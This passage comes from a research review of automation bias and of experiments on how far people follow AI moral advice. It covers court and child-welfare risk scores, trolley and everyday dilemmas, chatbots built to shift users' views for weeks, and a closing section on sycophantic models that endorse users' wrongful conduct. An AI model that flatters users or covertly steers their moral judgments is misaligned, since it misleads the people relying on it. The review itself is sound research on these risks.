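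Neither study was an experiment, so other changes in Kentucky could have affected the results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk score in each of nearly 1,900 cases. Seeing the score had little effect overall on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some results suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. These differences are less certain than the overall result because they are based on smaller groups of cases.

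Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have been good at spotting bad advice. They decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

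*Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) discusses the study as evidence of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. The study fits neither label well. In terms of the formula, b was lower than a, which is what a good operator should achieve. The screeners had already heard the caller's story and could read the family's records, a kind of advantage that the students in the simulator barely used. The study shows that the scores the screeners rejected were more often faulty, but it can't show that their overrides were right, because nobody knows what would have happened to each child under the other decision.

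*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that directly tested for selective reliance. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and decided which teacher's contract a school shouldn't renew. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, even when other information contradicted the prediction.

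In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed the advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. An official who behaved this way could cite the algorithm when it supported a prejudice and "professional judgment" when it didn't. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. A scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to pursue parents who received childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made the civil servants more careful. That is plausible, but civil servants might also have been less likely to follow advice selectively all along.

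Together, these studies make it unlikely that public officials usually follow a score. The Kentucky judges mostly went back to deciding as they had before, and the Pennsylvania screeners overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. Both groups had more time per case than a pilot, and information that the score didn't include. The conclusion is less certain for a chatbot that writes three fluent paragraphs about a case, because officials may agree with its argument, and a number between 1 and 20 doesn't include one.

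### Remedies

The most natural remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with the flight simulator by warning some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to answer for something else, such as speed, didn't reduce these errors.

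*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students made more mistakes when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots in a simulated modern cockpit accountable, but this didn't clearly change the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Professionals may already feel as accountable as they ever will, in which case an extra warning adds nothing. Personality may also explain the link, since careful pilots probably both check more and feel more responsible.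 Many of the pilots later "remembered" seeing evidence that had never been there, so a sincere account of a decision doesn't prove that anyone checked.

Explanations often fail to prevent automation bias, though they are the remedy AI developers can most easily supply. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and adding pictures of what the model had focused on only cut the loss to about 9. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't undo the harm from its biased answers either, though the estimates were extremely imprecise.

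Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. Only the step-by-step explanation clearly improved accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. They conclude that explanations help doctors catch the model's errors.

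Their own figures give little support for that. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered directly. Radiologists did worst with the list of possibilities, giving its first suggestion 80% of the time when that suggestion and the reasons for it were wrong, even though listing alternatives is supposed to keep doctors open to other diagnoses.

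Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If an AI draws a route through a maze, a person can check it at a glance, but verifying an explanation of a rare blood disease may take longer than making the diagnosis.

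Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* describes this and similar measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing, as more reliable than explanations for one-off decisions. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on matching photographs of faces, calls the evidence preliminary. Three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. The measures were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This matters here because judging whether a patient is dangerous is closer to an ethics case than matching faces is.

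Deciding first may also lower accuracy when the AI's advice is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show how well deciding first protects against bad advice.

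Everett and colleagues also noticed that the chatbot's analysis seemed to drift towards what the doctor had written, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering her answer. If it did, the chatbot would share more of the doctor's errors and correct fewer of them. The intensive care doctor could avoid this by writing her view down somewhere the chatbot can't see it.

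Simple reminders do little. In a second simulator study, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding the word "verify" to every instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference to errors. Ordering students to check every instruction didn't clearly help either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost accuracy, so training probably reduces the problem without removing it.

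No single remedy works everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. Laws that rely on human oversight of AI often assume that the human will catch its mistakes, but these experiments suggest that whether this happens depends heavily on how the work is set up.

### From factual advice to ethical advice

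Some ethical advice contains errors that anyone can recognise, and automation bias research applies directly to those errors. If a chatbot misses a patient's valid written refusal and recommends continuing treatment, a doctor who follows that advice makes an error of commission, as the students did. The research also applies to factual errors in moral advice, such as an invented survival rate.

Errors of omission probably transfer too, and researchers could study them without agreeing on what the doctor should decide. They could put important information in a patient's chart, such as an old letter in which he describes what he would want, and leave it out of the adviser's list of considerations. Then they could count how many doctors find the letter with and without the list. If doctors behave like the students in the simulator, a list that looks complete will make them search less. This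 would apply equally whether the advice consists of questions or a verdict.

The formula can't be used when values conflict, because calculating a and b requires an agreed answer. Researchers can still measure how often people change their minds and whether good reasons persuade them more than bad ones, as experiments with moral advice have done.

The intensive care doctor also can't check advice the way the students could. They could compare the aid's instruction with a gauge that was always right, but she has no such gauge for the claim that a slim chance of survival isn't worth another two weeks on a ventilator. She may find a moral reason easy to assess, which would make explanations more useful than they are in radiology, or she may find it convincing just because nothing contradicts it. She also gets little feedback. The doctors in the drug experiments could at least see who recovered,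 but she will never learn how the patient would have fared under the other decision.

Deciding first is the easiest remedy to apply to a case without an agreed answer, because writing down a view before asking for advice doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Accountability for accuracy can't be applied to such a case. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that the doctor will have to explain her decision to both children in her own words, but none of these experiments tested that.

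Factual advice can still change how people weigh values. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score, which contained no moral recommendation, made participants' predictions more accurate. But it also led them to give risk more weight when deciding on release and made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. If a tool estimated a 70% chance that the intensive care doctor's patient would refuse treatment, she might similarly give that number more weight than anything his daughter could tell her.

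## Experiments on whether people follow AI moral advice, and why

Researchers can measure the influence of moral advice by giving randomly chosen people opposite recommendations about the same case and comparing how much their judgments differ. They can also learn something about why the advice changes people's judgments by varying the adviser's name or the reasons it gives.

### Advice about the trolley problem

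In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an experiment based on the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills a stranger by pushing them off a bridge into its path. The researchers had asked ChatGPT in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged the case.

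The advice had a large effect. Among participants who knew that it came from ChatGPT, 63% thought pushing was right if the advice favoured sacrifice, compared with 25% if the advice opposed it. Among participants who read advice credited to a "moral advisor", with no mention of AI, the figures were 72% and 17%.

Even so, 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them. Some of them were probably wrong, because a 55-point gap between randomly assigned groups means the advice changed the answers of more than a quarter of its readers on average. People can sincerely deny being influenced, since they never see how they would have answered without the advice. Surveys that ask users whether chatbots affect their moral views will therefore probably underestimate how many are influenced.

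A chatbot usually gives an argument with its advice, which might explain why the advice persuades people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in a preregistered follow-up with 1,269 participants, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*). They took one transcript that favoured sacrifice and one that opposed it, and deleted the argument from half the copies, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger after reading the advice.

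| Named adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Participants were no more likely to follow advice that came with an argument, although they found it more plausible. They rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 out of 6 with an argument and 3.29 without. The adviser's name made no clear difference to whether they followed the advice either. The gap between the two kinds of advice was somewhat wider for the moral adviser in both experiments, so a human name may have a small advantage, but the differences in the follow-up could be due to chance.

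Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they accept any recommendation as an easy way out and decide afterwards that it was plausible. Their evidence is that participants who followed ChatGPT's advice considered it less of a moral authority than the moral adviser but rated the same advice as more plausible. On their account, these participants were making up for the chatbot's lack of authority.

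People may have followed the advice because it brought relief, but nobody measured whether it did. The researchers reject the alternative, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible, arguing that this would require random assignment to have failed. But the adviser's name alone could change how plausible the advice seems, even if random assignment worked. For example, people who expect little of a chatbot may be impressed by a sensible answer.

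A simpler explanation for why deleting ChatGPT's argument made no difference is that readers could supply most of it themselves. Anyone who reads the trolley problem can see that five deaths are worse than one, and that pushing a man off a bridge is killing him. Even without an argument, a recommendation draws attention to whichever point supports it. The considerations in the intensive care doctor's case are less obvious, so she could learn something new from an argument.

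The follow-up had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people. In other research, most people reject pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push raised support for it from a minority to about three in four.

### Selling a laptop to your uncle

Landes and colleagues chose situations that people might really ask a chatbot about, rather than rare ones such as deciding whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. In another, someone's favourite band is playing on the night of a birthday party they have promised to attend. Participants, all in the UK, indicated what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

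In the first study, 189 participants judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. Those who received selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who received altruistic advice. Whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or Shields made no detectable difference.

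Participants nevertheless rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. When the advice was selfish, they trusted the two about equally. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

This study is weak evidence that human and AI advisers are equally persuasive. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference between them could be as large as 9 to 13 points, nearly as large as the advice's whole effect. The trolley experiments were much larger and also found little difference, so they are the main evidence for this conclusion.

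A name on a screen may also be too weak a cue to affect people. In the second study, 490 people used an AI system called AdviceAI before it advised them on a dilemma, believing they were helping to test it. They first gave their own answers to several dilemmas, including the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. Then they twice asked AdviceAI about a problem of their choice, and saw its advice on one of the other dilemmas.

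AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, participants rated the useless version −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the useful one 38.

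Finally, everyone received one of the sensible paragraphs from the first study and judged the laptop or car dilemma again. The absurd answers hadn't made AdviceAI any less persuasive. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed people's judgments about 24 points apart if AdviceAI had been useful until then, and about 29 points apart if it had been useless. The difference between those figures could be due to chance, but here the margin of error is small enough to suggest that a good record adds at most about 5 points to the gap.

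The study shows only that a sensible paragraph still persuades people who have good reason to doubt its source. A bad record may still hurt an adviser in ordinary life. Participants who had seen the useless version said they were less willing to follow AdviceAI, but the experiment required them to read one more answer. Someone whose own chatbot gave useless advice would probably stop asking it.

People might react this way because they read carefully and judge a reason on its merits, whoever gives it. Or they might follow any recommendation that looks normal. In the third study, Landes and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by varying the reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. Some read the original paragraph, which pointed out that the extra $100 could pay for education or future upgrades. Others read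 a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to keep the texts similar in length. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

Answers became about 7 points more selfish after the bare recommendation. The good reasons did not have a significantly larger effect. After the absurd reasons, answers moved about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise to the uncle. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

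Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons made them rethink their answer, but their answers did not move significantly further. Across all three groups, most participants said the AI had not affected their answer, as did 80% in the first trolley experiment.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly. They argue that people check that a recommendation "seems good enough" and then accept it because the AI made it, without weighing the reasons for it. They compare this to glancing over code to check that nothing looks broken before running it.

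### Is it deference?

The conclusion depends heavily on the finding that good reasons worked no better than none, which is less certain than it sounds. Taken together, the group given good reasons and the group given a bare recommendation moved by 8.4 points. If the bare recommendation moved people by 7 points, good reasons must have moved them by about 10. That 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but by a rough calculation the data are also compatible with good reasons adding 7 points, which would make them twice as persuasive as a bare recommendation. The trolley follow-up makes such a large advantage less likely, since the argument didn't help there either, but in both experiments the story already made the main considerations plain.

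The retelling of the laptop dilemma, for instance, mentioned both prices. A reader who has just seen a recommendation to sell for more, followed by the figures $200 and $300, can see the advantage and may have weighed it without the AI stating it as a reason. Researchers could test this by giving one group the retelling and another group the reasons, both without a recommendation. If the reasons alone shifted people's judgments as much as the full advice did, deference would be a poor explanation of the advice's effect.

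The third study also used only selfish advice. People already know why they might want an extra $100, and may only need someone to say it's all right to take it. Reasons might matter more for altruistic advice, since following it means giving something up. In the second study, altruistic advice with reasons influenced people, but nobody has repeated that comparison without the reasons.

People's rejection of the absurd advice shows that they read and judged it. Landes and colleagues treat this as a minimal check, like noticing a spelling mistake in a suspicious email. But people might also have reasoned that if the best argument for breaking a promise involves sentient laptops, there probably isn't a good argument for it. This would explain why they moved towards keeping the promise instead of staying where they were. They might also have moved because they disliked siding with a ridiculous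 adviser, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The second study is also hard to explain as deference. Someone who defers to an adviser should care whether it is reliable, yet AdviceAI was just as influential after it recommended potted plants as a remedy for lazy colleagues. Landes and colleagues reply that people defer to one piece of advice at a time. But people might be neither weighing the reasons nor trusting the adviser. A suggested answer can pull people's own answers towards it whatever its source, much as a high asking price raises the offers for a house.

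A warning that the system is unreliable should make the doctor more careful if she is deferring to it, but would do little if the suggested answer influences her whether or not she trusts the system. The experiments make it unlikely that these participants were mainly learning new moral reasons from the AI. None of the experiments used advice that asks questions, so they don't show whether people who answer questions think harder.

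### Distrusting an adviser and following it

People say they trust AI advisers less than human ones, and many also distrust advisers who would harm one person to help several. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas about killing one person to save more. In some, the death was the means of saving the others, as when people hiding from enemy soldiers smother a crying baby. In others, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a ward with several patients to a room with one. A human or AI adviser then gave either utilitarian advice, based on an action's overall consequences, or advice based on the principle that killing is wrong.

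Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human one, even when both gave the same advice. Those who agreed with the AI's advice on one case still expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human. Participants distrusted utilitarian advisers mainly when one person's death was the means of saving others. When the death was a side effect, most participants favoured the sacrifice themselves and trusted utilitarian advisers more. After adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advice, the analysis showed less trust in utilitarian advisers in both kinds of case.

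The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman who has planned to spend a week building houses for charity could instead stay with her mother, who is housebound and lonely after an operation. People again put less trust in the adviser who recommended doing the most good overall, but in the helping dilemmas this was because they disagreed with the advice. When the adviser accepted killing, some distrust remained after adjusting for agreement with the advice. This distrust was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI, possibly because participants expected an AI to be utilitarian.

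Myers and Everett measured trust and willingness to take advice, but didn't test whether the advice changed anyone's judgment. Trust in an adviser and the adviser's influence can differ a great deal. In the trolley experiments, about three-quarters of the people who read that pushing was right agreed, even though that sort of advice ought to lower trust in an adviser. The participants who trusted Shields more than ChatGPT were no more persuaded by him. Distrust of AI in surveys is therefore weak evidence that people will resist its advice, although it may stop some of them from asking for it.

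In the first of four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, 1,168 participants, mostly students, chose between a utilitarian option and a deontological one, which follows a moral rule such as the ban on killing. One group received no advice. Deontological advice raised the estimated share choosing the deontological option from about 42% to between 56% and 57%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect, with the share between 42% and 44%. It made no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human expert.

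This fits the distrust of utilitarian advisers well, but two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis weren't moral ones, which makes the comparison less clear. One was about whether to travel by train or bus, and it is hard to see what deontological advice on that choice would be.

The result also conflicts with the trolley experiments, in which the advice to push seems to have been very persuasive. Wolff's fourth study, with 358 participants, suggests an explanation. It used the same case of the stranger on the bridge, but participants decided what to do before reading any advice. Only five of the 103 people who refused to push changed their minds after reading advice to push, compared with ten of the 31 who chose to push and then read advice not to.

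People who have already committed to an answer may be much harder to influence. In the trolley experiments, participants read the advice before giving any answer. If this explains the difference, the doctor has another reason to write down her own view first. But this compares separate experiments, one with American adults and one mainly with German students. Wolff also asked participants how likely they were to make the same decision again, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

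AI advice can still influence people who have already given their own answer. The AdviceAI users answered at the start, yet moved by an average of 18.5 points. They used a slider, so many could shift towards the advice without changing sides. Wolff also used a slider for the second answer, but counted people as switching only if they crossed the middle.

In another of the four studies, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people usually followed them. When the two disagreed, people followed whichever advice seemed more helpful and didn't consistently side with the AI or the human. So a hospital that worries about a chatbot's influence can't assume that a colleague's opposing view will outweigh it.

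### Advice to lie for money

In all these experiments, a selfish answer had no real consequences. Someone who says that the uncle should get his laptop for $200 might act differently with a real laptop and a real $100 at stake. In *Corrupted by algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) tested conduct instead. Participants read advice, written by an AI or by people, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. They then reported the result of a die roll and could earn more money by lying about it.

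Advice to be dishonest led to more lying, and the effect was about the same whether an AI or a person wrote it. Advice to be honest had little effect. According to Wolff's review of the research, telling participants that the advice came from an AI didn't reliably weaken its influence. A label reading "written by AI" therefore seems unlikely to protect people from bad moral advice.

This is the best evidence here that AI advice can change what people do as well as what they say. But the task was designed to make lying easy and profitable, and the lies only cost the researchers some money. People might resist the same advice if the lie hurt someone they knew.

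### Permission and encouragement

The die-rolling result suggests that people respond more to permission to act selfishly than to encouragement to act well. Almost everyone already knows that lying for money is wrong, so they learn nothing new from advice to be honest. But if they receive advice to lie, they learn that somebody thinks lying is acceptable, and they have an excuse if they were already tempted.

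The AdviceAI study seems to support this. Answers moved by an average of 22.2 points after selfish advice and 14.8 points after altruistic advice, even though people trusted AdviceAI less when its advice was selfish. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the averages count movement in either direction, including away from the advice. The contrast is greater for net movement. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, while altruistic advice moved them between 6 and 11 points towards the altruistic one.

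But people had more room to become selfish. In the third study, which used the same two dilemmas, the average answer before the advice was about 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, which left 25 points to move towards altruism and 75 towards selfishness. If the starting point was similar in the second study, altruistic advice worked at least as well as selfish advice relative to the room available. It would have moved people between a quarter and almost half of the way to the altruistic end of the scale, while selfish advice would have moved them about a quarter of the way to the selfish end.

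Wolff's results are also mixed. The second study, with 754 participants and 20 everyday dilemmas, included a group that received no advice, so it can show how far each kind of advice moved people. The table gives the model's estimates for a typical participant and results from the fourth study, in which people decided before reading opposing advice.

| Experiment | After selfish advice | After altruistic advice |
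|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, second study | About 18 points more selfish | 6 to 11 points more altruistic |
| Wolff, second study, AI adviser | Selfish choices rose from 37% to 50% | Selfish choices fell from 37% to 31% |
| Wolff, second study, human adviser | Selfish choices rose from 37% to 47% | Selfish choices fell from 37% to 27% |
| Wolff, fourth study, both advisers | 11% switched to the selfish option | 30% switched to the altruistic option |

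Selfish advice changed more choices than altruistic advice when the adviser was an AI, but the two had about the same effect when participants thought the advice reflected what most people in a survey had said. Perhaps an AI is as good as people at making selfishness feel permissible but worse at making someone feel that others expect better of them. This explanation is a guess based on a small difference, and the slight lead for human advisers disappears in other comparisons.

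In the fourth study, altruistic advice was almost three times as likely as selfish advice to change a decision, which seems to be the opposite of the AdviceAI result. But this compares people who had made different first choices. Only those who had first chosen selfishly could switch to the altruistic option, and they were a minority who may have felt uneasy about their choice. Those who could switch to the selfish option had already chosen to help. Landes and colleagues made a fairer comparison by assigning selfish or altruistic advice at random, whatever people had first answered.

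Wolff also argues that altruistic advice is generally more persuasive, partly because people's choices matched it more often in the second study. But most people in that study would have chosen the altruistic option without advice, so many of those matches were not due to persuasion. Comparison with the group that received no advice is a much better measure of persuasion, and it shows no consistent advantage for either kind of advice.

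The evidence that advice permitting wrongdoing sways people more than advice against it therefore comes mostly from the die-rolling experiment, the only one that involved money. People who stand to gain may be easier to corrupt than to improve, while those judging a case about an invented character's laptop may not be tempted at all. Researchers could test this by giving people real choices on which they start out evenly divided, so that both kinds of advice have equal room to change their decisions, and by including a group that gets no advice.

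### From online volunteers to professionals

None of these experiments studied people deciding cases from their own work. The participants were mostly members of online panels in the UK and the United States, or German students, and many took part for a small payment or course credit. Someone with five minutes for a survey and no stake in a hypothetical dilemma may accept a recommendation just to finish. A doctor deciding a real case has to explain her decision to the patient's family, and may think about it for weeks afterwards.

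A doctor who has sat with the patient's children also knows things about the case that the adviser doesn't, as the child-welfare screeners did when they overrode faulty risk scores. The participants, by contrast, had only the few sentences on the screen, which the adviser had too. Experience with earlier patients may also give the doctor a firmer starting view than people have about whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

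Other differences could make her more open to influence than the participants were. They never asked for advice on the test dilemma, whereas she would consult a chatbot because she was unsure. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may be especially likely to defer on questions of medical ethics, where the facts are complicated and the outcomes uncertain. The participants also read only one fixed paragraph, while a real chatbot would answer her objections, and longer conversations may persuade people more.

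The advice in these experiments came from older models. The trolley transcripts date from December 2022, and by the time of the follow-up ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on that dilemma. GPT-4o wrote the advice about the laptop under instructions to argue for one side in four sentences. A newer model might mention the uncle's feelings and the $100 in the same answer, or find a consideration that the user had missed. Its reasons might then persuade people where these didn't.

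It is therefore unclear whether professionals would be easier or harder to sway than the volunteers. An experiment could give intensive care doctors written cases from their own field, ask for a decision, and then show them a recommendation with good reasons, poor reasons or none. The poor reasons should be ones a tired doctor might accept, such as a survival rate from the wrong group of patients, because very few doctors would be persuaded by absurd ones.

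## Effects on moral views and moral skill over time

Most participants in the experiments on AI moral advice judged a case within minutes of reading the advice, so the influence might have faded by the next day. Two teams tested this by contacting their participants again two weeks later. There is much less evidence on whether people become better or worse at judging moral questions on their own, which is harder to study.

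### Moral views two weeks later

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, turned GPT-4o into two chatbots, one with rule-based ethics and one with utilitarian ethics. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma right after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them all alone again.

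Counting how often people accept a harmful act would be a crude way to measure their moral outlook, because someone who would kill one person to save five may care a lot about saving lives or may just not mind killing very much. Lyu and colleagues separated these possibilities using process dissociation, which needs two kinds of dilemma. In ten of their 20 dilemmas, the harmful act produces the best overall result, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both count against it. For example, people hiding from soldiers might smother a crying baby to save the whole group from being killed in the first kind of dilemma, but only to save the group from being put to work in the second.

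The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm anyway with probability D, and otherwise accept it. Both values can then be worked out from how often the person rejects the harmful act:

U = P(reject when the harm isn't worth it) − P(reject when the harm is worth it)

D = P(reject when the harm is worth it) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose two people each reject four of the ten acts that would produce the best result. The first person also rejects nine of the ten that wouldn't, which gives a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. The second rejects six of those, which gives a U of 0.2 and a D of 0.5. The first person cares more about both consequences and rules, but the two would have received the same score if we had only counted their answers to the first ten dilemmas.

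The table shows average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average across all three sessions and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

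Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their inclination towards rules and by d = 0.98 in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, and each group kept most of its shift, but the difference between the groups on rules had shrunk by about two-fifths.

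The later figures may also overstate how much people's outlook had changed, because the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time. They had exchanged two or three messages with the chatbot about each dilemma and then committed to an answer, which some probably remembered. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the effect of memory. That seems right for the details of a conversation, but people may well remember their decision on a dilemma such as whether to smother a baby. New dilemmas in the last session would have shown whether participants had adopted a principle or just kept their earlier answers.

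The second experiment looked for effects beyond the dilemmas. After 274 Americans had judged the 20 cases, either alone or with one of the chatbots, they rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a gun ban and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by making people more inclined towards rules, had lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot made people more inclined towards consequences, but this had no detectable effect on their support for any policy.

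Surprisingly, the same change turned people against both abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules would rather do nothing than risk doing wrong, so they resist adopting any new policy. A more mundane explanation is that the rule-based chatbot got people used to saying no. Someone who says no more often, whatever the question, gets a higher score for rule-based thinking and would also reject more policies.

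The estimates are also indirect. They combine the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the link between those inclinations and policy views. Only the effect comes from random assignment, so the link may not be causal. Religious people, for instance, may both favour rules and oppose abortion without one causing the other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that discussing trolley and crying-baby dilemmas changes how people would vote.

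Teng and colleagues had a narrower aim, to change how wrong people thought particular acts were. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate acts such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each of four such acts, they talked to the chatbot about it for five minutes. The chatbot pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating another four acts, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

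Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating of the acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Twenty-six of them had also judged at least one act leniently, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. The further changes over the two weeks could be due to chance.

The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift in the acts that participants rated but did not discuss. High ratings of those acts did not fall during the session, so the immediate effect seems real. By the follow-up, however, they had fallen too. Some of the lasting change may therefore be drift, but it is hard to tell how much from so few participants.

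The change also seems to have been narrow. Participants who came to see an act as less wrong didn't want a clearly lighter punishment for it, perhaps because the chatbot had never argued about punishment. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, since earlier research found that people stopped conforming to others' opinions within three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and arguing with people about their own answers for five minutes puts more pressure on them than telling them what others think.

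Both teams measured the effect of a single session with a chatbot built to push people in a chosen direction. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, and its verdicts can change with the wording of a question, so its influence on one user may partly cancel out over many conversations unless it leans consistently one way. These experiments suggest that a company could build in such a leaning and shift users' answers for at least two weeks.

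### Approval on request

The best-documented bias in real chatbots is towards the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026; preprint 2025). They report that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their conduct in 51% of cases. The models' endorsement rate was 47% in another test, which used 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

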